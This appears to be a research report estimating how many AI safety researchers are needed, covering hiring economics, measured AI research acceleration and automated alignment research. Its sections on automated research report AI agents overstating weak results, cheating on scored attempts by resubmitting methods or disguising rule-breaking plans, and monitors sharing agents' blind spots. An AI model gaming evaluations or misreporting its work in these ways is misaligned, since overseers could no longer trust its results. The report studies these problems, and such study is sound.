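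The supply of workers to a single employer usually responds more to pay than the supply to the whole field does, because one employer can hire from its rivals. Lehr estimates that a firm that cut inventors' pay by 10% would lose about 26% of them. *Defensive Hiring* argues that established companies sometimes recruit researchers partly to make hiring more expensive for potential competitors, and that this works best when the supply of researchers responds little to pay. Nobody seems to have shown that AI companies hire safety researchers for this reason, but their offers raise nonprofits' costs whatever the motive.

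Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* that subsidising research raises the demand for scientists but achieves little if universities do not train more of them. AI safety funders already subsidise the supply of junior researchers through fellowships. To increase the supply of research leads, they would have to pay for several years of supervised work after the fellowship, or for experienced scientists in other fields to retrain.

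## Whether AI research automation replaces safety researchers or multiplies them

Training a research lead takes years, and AI systems may take over much of the work before today's trainees are ready. AI lowers the value of hiring another researcher if it substitutes for researchers by doing the same work for less money, and raises it if it complements them by doing other work they can build on. The same AI system can replace one employee and make another more valuable.

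### A project with two tasks

Suppose coding takes four fifths of a researcher's time and judgement takes the rest. Judgement here means choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding s times as fast and does nothing for judgement, output rises by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

| Speed of coding (s) | Output | Share of time spent on judgement | Gain from making judgement twice as fast |
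| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 96% | 93% |

If coding becomes ten times faster, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level and judgement becomes the scarce input. Even infinitely fast coding could not raise output more than fivefold.

The effect on jobs depends on whether the people who code can also make research decisions. Suppose a team has one lead, who makes the decisions, and four engineers, who carry them out, and AI makes coding ten times faster. If everyone can do both tasks, the team shifts most of its time to making decisions and produces 3.6 times as much. If only the lead can make decisions, output does not rise, and one engineer could do all the coding with time to spare. But a second lead would double output, because the four engineers could keep up with ten leads.

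### How much faster research has become at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on research automation comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, interviews with about 15 employees, and internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

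Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

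Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The assessment therefore does not show whether safety research has sped up as much as the rest of the research.

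Anthropic's own estimate was similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a public report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. In a private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

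The cause is more disputed than the speed-up itself. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People could have made that improvement in method without automated researchers. That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged it too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Another possibility was that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model.

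METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI assistance alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. But the evidence on bottlenecks is redacted, so the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement.

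### What a doubling implies for each researcher

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She notes that models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If the two contribute equally and only the second speeds up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall speed of progress.

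Finding better methods also takes both labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C)

If C stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times to allow for a smaller AI contribution. She then raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up.

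Under the same formula, a tenfold increase in labour can raise or lower how much another researcher adds, so the size of the increase alone does not settle whether to hire. If AI makes each researcher ten times as productive, one more researcher adds √10, or about 3.2, times as much as before. If AI systems instead do the work of nine more people for each researcher, without needing that researcher, one more person adds only 1/√10, or about 32%, of what they would have added before. Total research output is the same in both cases.

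Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling counts against the strongest claims that research will soon run short of computing power, because progress sped up without faster growth in compute. Davidson still thinks compute could become a limit later. If it does, human and AI researchers would both add less.

Staff reports deserve less weight than the calculation. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In a separate METR (2026) survey, published in May, respondents' median estimates were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

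Code output raises the same problem. Anthropic reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a post published by METR in July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled what an individual researcher achieves. Others at METR disagreed. A commenter on the post pointed out that if other tasks were a strict bottleneck and had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise therefore suggests either that writing more code can partly replace careful thought, or that much of the extra code has little value. Another commenter's experience fits the second explanation better, since their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

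METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a randomised trial rather than relying on impressions. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned to them. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered one task with a measurable result, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

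Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, but even if they had spent no time on it and had done the rest at their old speed, total output would have risen by only about 35%. So if AI did cause most of the doubling, much of its contribution in August came from speeding up work that people still led.

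*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a short trend from one company, but forecasts of slower progress have been inaccurate. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

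### Tests of research judgement

AI does worse at research when nobody can score the result automatically. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published tests that included designing new evaluations of AI models, a central part of technical safety work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

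METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An evaluation can apparently meet that minimum standard without being one METR would use. But after this much improvement in a year, employers should not assume that judgement will stay scarce for long.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They gave it six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments, to answer each of the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

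The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested reasonable hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, and none recommended acceptance. These reviews identified many of the faults the researchers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use.

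Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models. But a second AI system from another company repeated nearly all the same failures on one of the papers. Engineers who carry out other people's plans have more reason to worry about these results than research leads do.

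### Automated alignment research

Agents have done much better on alignment problems that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that benchmarks can measure, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. It then shared its score with the other agents and tried again.

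To guard against false success, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents, disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and tested the best methods on larger models. On all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

The agents' methods were compared with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven faults, and the researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

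An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting hardware, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead over the human ideas is luck. A fairer trial would give people the same computing power and let them iterate, perhaps with AI assistants.

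A second experiment is more worrying for research leads. On problems with a clear score, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, with no measurable benefit from the researcher's idea.

People still chose the faults, selected and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules. Agents need a good benchmark to improve against, and METR found that models were poor at designing evaluations. Together, the two findings suggest that AI will replace much of the work of improving scores, while people who can judge what to measure will become more valuable.

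Chen and colleagues also used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. It had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten chosen faults. Still, the result concerns a production model, and on those faults the automated process came close to matching the results of the company's full training.

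### Why safety may be harder to automate

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why success on benchmarks may not extend to the whole of alignment research. A capabilities researcher can train a model, measure whether it improved, and change the method, but a safety researcher cannot release a dangerous model to find out whether it causes a catastrophe. Safety researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or analysis of the model's internals, and judge how well it predicts the model's behaviour in untested situations.

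People get such judgements wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

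Errors by copies of the same AI also tend to coincide. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five share one blind spot, that chance could be close to 10%, and a safety team that treats the studies as independent will be far too confident.

Cheating by AI agents adds to the work of checking their research. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged method to get a lucky score, while some disguised plans that broke the rules. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Spending an hour checking each of the 1,601 methods would take one person about 40 weeks of full-time work. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors for most of the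 checking, which saves time, but the monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents.

This argument is strongest for deciding whether a powerful model is safe to use. It is much weaker for jobs such as making a model resist known tricks, where the benchmarks measure most of what matters. Safety work is therefore likely to be automated unevenly, and employers may need fewer people for measurable tasks long before they can do without people to assess what the benchmarks miss.

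### Fewer junior jobs, and fewer future seniors

The employers that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected fewer junior technical jobs within two to five years. Some teams at frontier AI companies said their processes had "completely changed" in three years and that agents now build entire features. MATS Research concluded that automation may raise the standard for human contributions, because experienced engineers are better than juniors at spotting bad AI-written code.

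The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so two to five years may be too long. The interviews also recorded what employers expected rather than what they did. No published hiring data yet seem to show whether safety organisations have cut junior posts because of AI.

Hiring fewer junior researchers now would mean fewer senior researchers later. Suppose a junior researcher costs $150,000 a year and, while learning, does routine work worth most of that. If AI can do the same work for $15,000, the employer is in effect paying up to $135,000 a year for training, and has even more reason to leave the training to others.

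In the earlier example of the growth formula, each senior supervises three juniors and the number of seniors grows by 27.5% a year. If employers halve the number of juniors per senior, growth falls to 8.75% a year. Training time would have to fall from four years to two to make up for it.

AI might shorten training, because a junior who directs agents can see the results of many more experiments in a year. Chen ran the study of automated researchers as an Anthropic fellow, an encouraging example of what people early in their careers can do with agents. But a junior who accepts whatever the agents produce may learn little. Juniors might avoid this by predicting each result before the agents run the experiment, then comparing their prediction with the outcome. Nobody seems to have tested whether people develop research taste faster this way.

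### Hiring now, training overseers or buying computing power

The strongest argument for hiring as many researchers as possible now is that some work must be done before automation. Bowkis and colleagues describe a process in which each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. An error in the first generation could spread to all the later ones, so people have to check the first generation themselves. By contrast, if automated researchers soon work ten times as fast as people, a year-long project that can wait would take them about five weeks.

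Todd's extrapolation, if it is right, is a reason to hire people who can contribute almost immediately. Someone who starts in January 2027 would have about a year before research is close to fully automated, and a fellow who needs five years to become a research lead would be too late. But if automation takes ten years, cutting back on fellows would leave the field short of leads while it still needed them.

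The value of training people to direct and check AI researchers depends less on when automation arrives. Agents fail most clearly at judgement today, and someone who can find the flaw in an AI-written safety study would be useful whether automation comes sooner or later. The training could also suit experienced scientists from other fields, who already know how to question a result. The main objection is that models are improving at judgement too, and that human direction made no difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The training should therefore probably focus more on designing measurements and finding errors than on suggesting ideas for agents to try.

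The best argument for spending on computing power is the gap between $4 and $150 an hour. Cotra's formula also implies that a research organisation should split its budget about equally between labour and computing power, and that one spending 80% on salaries could produce 25% more by moving to an equal split. An organisation can also buy computing power without finding a supervisor for it.

But the formula assumes that more of one input can make up for less of the other. In the two-task example, extra experiments add nothing once the lead has no time to read the results. The companies also keep some of their strongest models for themselves, so outside organisations cannot buy access to them.

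Money does not limit the number of posts across most of the field, so a safety organisation may not have to choose between paying a salary and buying computing power. Research leads' time is harder to allocate, because checking an agent's work leaves them less time to teach juniors. Employers could combine the two by having juniors check the work first and leads look for errors they missed. Hiring juniors for this would require a different test from the timed coding exercises that many programmes use. Candidates could, for example, be asked to find the errors in a plausible AI-written study.

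## How many safety researchers are needed

At recent growth rates, the AI safety workforce would reach about 2,900 to 5,900 FTEs in 2030. Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of whether that would be enough. The projections below start from McAleese's 1,100 FTEs in September 2025.

| Annual growth | FTEs in 2028 | FTEs in 2030 | What the rate assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21% | 1,900 | 2,900 | The whole field follows the curve McAleese fitted to technical staff, which leaves out hiring at existing organisations |
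| 26% | 2,200 | 3,500 | The whole field grows as fast as his technical totals did between 2022 and 2025 |
| 40% | 3,000 | 5,900 | The whole rise in his combined totals was real growth |

The last row is the least likely, because part of that rise came from the second count's wider definition. Growth could also slow. If the field keeps adding about 233 people a year, the average between the two counts, it will have only about 2,300 in 2030. One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought the technical curves were already flattening into an S-shape. McAleese replied that his data stopped in September and so missed organisations founded later that year.

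### Comparisons with past projects

In the discussion of the 2025 count, one participant used ChatGPT to collect rough staff numbers for projects that might resemble AI safety.

| Project | People |
| --- | --- |
| Law of universal gravitation | 1 (Newton) |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 2020 | 2,000 researchers, 3,000 in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | 3,000 researchers |
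| ITER fusion experiment, since 2006 | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 in all |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators |
| Apollo programme | 400,000 |

The answer depends on which comparison from this list is used, because each fits a different kind of problem. If alignment lacks one deep idea, as gravitation did, a single person might supply it, and hiring thousands mainly raises the chance of including that person. If alignment requires building and testing a vast number of parts, Apollo is a closer comparison. Another participant pointed to climate change, with 690,900 green jobs in the United Kingdom alone in 2023, and a third objected that these are not research jobs. The same objection applies to Apollo, since many of its 400,000 workers built hardware.

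The participant who made the list concluded from the middle rows that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. But headcounts don't show how long people worked. If the Human Genome Project had 3,000 researchers throughout its 13 years, it used 39,000 person-years. If the AI safety workforce grows 26% a year, it would supply about 12,700 person-years from 2025 to 2030. The list is also biased towards successes. The exception is ITER, which is still unfinished after 20 years.

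A bigger difference is that the genome researchers could tell when they had finished. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment research must show that a system cannot be made to do certain things, even by an attacker, while ordinary AI research demonstrates what a system can do. A model that passes 99.9% of its safety tests may still fail in the cases that matter most. Alignment therefore needs people to look for failures as well as people to invent methods, and nobody knows how much searching is enough.

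### Ratios to capabilities work

Some people instead compare safety work with the effort that goes into making AI more powerful. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared the field's technical researchers, then about 300, with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 staff were on the scalable alignment team. These figures are good evidence of neglect, but they don't show what ratio would be adequate.

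Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites several proposals to devote a share of computing power or research budgets to safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share of computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

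All of these are shares of money or computing power, so converting them into a number of people requires choosing a workforce to apply them to. A third of the roughly 11,000 employees at Olson's four companies is about 3,700, ten times the safety staff she counted. A third of CSET's 519,000 American AI developers is 173,000, about 47 times as many.

A fixed ratio also assumes that the work of making a model safe grows in proportion to the model's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way to test this. It defines the "alignment burden" as the amount of a resource, such as training data or computing power, that a given method needs to bring a model to a set safety target. If the burden grows in proportion to N^α, where N is the model's size, and the budget grows in proportion to N, then safety's share of the budget changes in proportion to N^(α − 1).

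For a model ten times as large, an α of 0.8 would raise the burden 6.3-fold and cut safety's share by 37%. An α of 1.2 would raise the burden 16-fold and increase the share by 58%. A one-third share could therefore be too large for one generation of models and too small for the next. The definition covers one method and one resource at a time, and applying it to headcount is only an analogy.

### Estimates from a list of tasks

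The most direct method is to list the tasks and count the people each one takes. This worked for auditors because the Massachusetts proposal specifies the checks, and a rough calculation gave 43 people. Alignment has no agreed list of tasks. If it has 12 open subproblems and each warrants three competing approaches by teams of eight, it needs 288 researchers. With 40 subproblems and five approaches to each, teams of the same size would bring the total to 1,600, and neither estimate includes tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

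A commenter on the post *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment* called for quickly adding many more researchers and more money. But no government or large funder seems to have published a target for the number of safety researchers. The closest thing to one is the grantmaker Nick Beckstead's view, from 2019 or earlier, that there should not be 2,000 people working on AI strategy or technical safety.

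### What additional researchers add

These methods mostly treat researchers as interchangeable, with the thousandth adding as much as the tenth. Economists usually assume instead that the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers, S, raised to a power λ:

speed ∝ S^λ

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the field's speed by 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make the field about 1.4 times as fast, and ten times as many make it about three times as fast.

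Duplication is one reason for λ to be below 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that a second copy of the same paper is worth nothing, so extra people help only if the work divides into different useful tasks. Some work doesn't divide at all. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of people can finish it more than ten times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to work with AI.

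Researchers also have to keep up with one another's work. In a model from *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), a researcher at the frontier can advance it, but everyone else must first learn what has changed. About one action in 12 advances the frontier when there are 100 researchers, but only about one in 25 does when there are 400, because people spend more of their time catching up. If everyone acts equally often, four times as many researchers make progress only about twice as fast, which corresponds to λ = 0.5.

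Measured values of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, though values tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour. The older studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) give values from 0.10 to 0.56. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, but says λ is hard to estimate.

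*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates λ at 1.33 for the American economy, with a standard error of about 0.8, and could not rule out that research had no effect at all. The number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data held only about three years' worth of information on λ. The paper's best-supported estimate, 0.39, is for the chess program Stockfish, but it measures effort by the number of automated tests run each day, so it describes the return to testing rather than to people.

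| λ | Source | Speed with ten times the people | FTEs needed to triple the speed of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average | 1.6 times | 267,000 |
| 0.39 | Erdil and colleagues, chess | 2.5 times | 18,000 |
| 0.5 | *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* | 3.2 times | 9,900 |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 5.6 times | 4,800 |

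None of these values is easy to apply to a young field. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans found that progress slows in fields with many papers, but they note that researchers in small, new fields may explore several avenues before settling on one. Newcomers to AI safety might therefore duplicate less work than newcomers to a mature science. But if most of them follow a few research leads who all work on similar questions, they will duplicate more.

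Measurement is also harder in a new field. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow measure of effort can grow much faster than a broad one when a field is starting out. In AI safety, the number of dedicated staff and the number of papers are already growing at very different rates. Alignment also has no equivalent of the rating that shows how much chess programs have improved.

A λ between 0.4 and 0.75 seems a reasonable guess for AI safety. Tripling the field's speed would then take roughly 5,000 to 17,000 people, and nobody knows whether that is the speed the problem requires.

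### How the date of transformative AI changes the answer

Someone who needs three years of training can't contribute to a problem whose outcome is settled in two years. The table compares such a trainee with an experienced engineer who needs three months to get started. The table counts no useful work from either person during these periods, which slightly understates what trainees contribute.

| Time until the outcome is settled | Trainee's contribution | Engineer's contribution |
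| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0 | 1.75 years |
| 5 years | 2 years | 4.75 years |
| 10 years | 7 years | 9.75 years |

In the two-year case, the trainee sets the field back. Supervising each trainee for three hours a week takes about seven weeks of a senior person's time in total. In the ten-year case, the trainee contributes nearly three quarters as much as the engineer.

AI research may well be automated soon enough to affect how many safety researchers are needed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Someone who starts three years of training in January 2027 would finish in January 2030, about 18 months later. By then, automated researchers might supply far more labour than any hiring plan could.

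In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence cannot determine the date precisely and that people should plan a mix of work that covers the whole range of possible dates. If the three cases in the table have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the trainee's expected contribution is 2.9 years and the engineer's is 5.4. So training is still worthwhile, though experienced people are expected to contribute almost twice as much.

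A 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project argued that work to enlarge a field, improve its abilities or set its direction is most valuable early, and that other work is better left until people can see the problem more clearly. Training programmes enlarge the field, so the case for running one weakens as the problem gets closer.

In Gan's model, acting early also works better, because safety knowledge lowers every later risk. In one scenario, AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top experts in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, more heavily at the start, cuts this to 51%. Such a period is long enough for a company to reassign chips but too short to train a research lead.

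The AI safety field could hire people who are already trained. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), which Coefficient Giving funded, estimated that 403 consultancies with a total of 3.3 million employees had about 1,100 capable machine-learning researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. Eight firms took part in a three-day trial on removing knowledge from a model. Three earned a recommendation for technical safety work, and two earned a conditional one.

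Hiring all 1,100 would nearly triple McAleese's estimate of the technical workforce within months, although many would presumably be unavailable. Even the good firms wanted an outside expert, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction. Hiring from this reserve could therefore meet a sudden need for staff, but it would increase the demand for research leads.

### A few thousand people or many more

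The case for a few thousand people depends on those people being "focused". About 20 large centres, all working towards one result, did most of the Human Genome Project, while McAleese's 1,100 FTEs are spread over 116 organisations with different aims. If λ is low, better coordination could achieve more than doubling the headcount would.

Another participant in the discussion accepted that a few thousand might be enough, but thought it much worse to have too few people than too many. A standard rule from inventory planning shows how to account for this. If being one researcher short does nine times as much harm as having one too many, the field should grow until there is only a 10% chance that it needs more. Somebody whose best guess is 3,000, but who sees a 10% chance that the number needed exceeds 30,000, should therefore aim for 30,000. This argument assumes that surplus people do little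 harm, so it fails if they take supervision away from colleagues who need it.

A third view is that the difficulty of alignment is too uncertain for any estimate to mean much. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes the extreme position that no number of alignment researchers would be enough and that the money might do more good elsewhere. At the other extreme, alignment may turn out to be easy enough for the people already working on it to solve.

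The number of safety researchers needed is too uncertain to set a precise target, but it is still possible to judge whether growth is worthwhile. Suppose alignment could take anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000 person-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Within that range, every doubling of total effort raises the chance of success by about 10 percentage points. If there is also a 50% chance that alignment is impossible, each doubling adds about 5 points. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* considered a similar rule, in which each doubling of cumulative effort cuts the risk by 5 to 10% of its current level. Ten times the effort would then remove 16 to 30% of the risk. Under either rule, the field has enough people when another doubling would cost more than it is worth.

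At 40% growth a year, the field would reach 5,000 people in early 2030 and 50,000 in 2037, so supporters of either target should want it to keep growing for the next three years. They disagree about whether to start on projects such as new university departments, which could supply tens of thousands of researchers but would take a decade to do so. Anyone who expects transformative AI within that decade has little reason to build them, however many researchers the problem needs.
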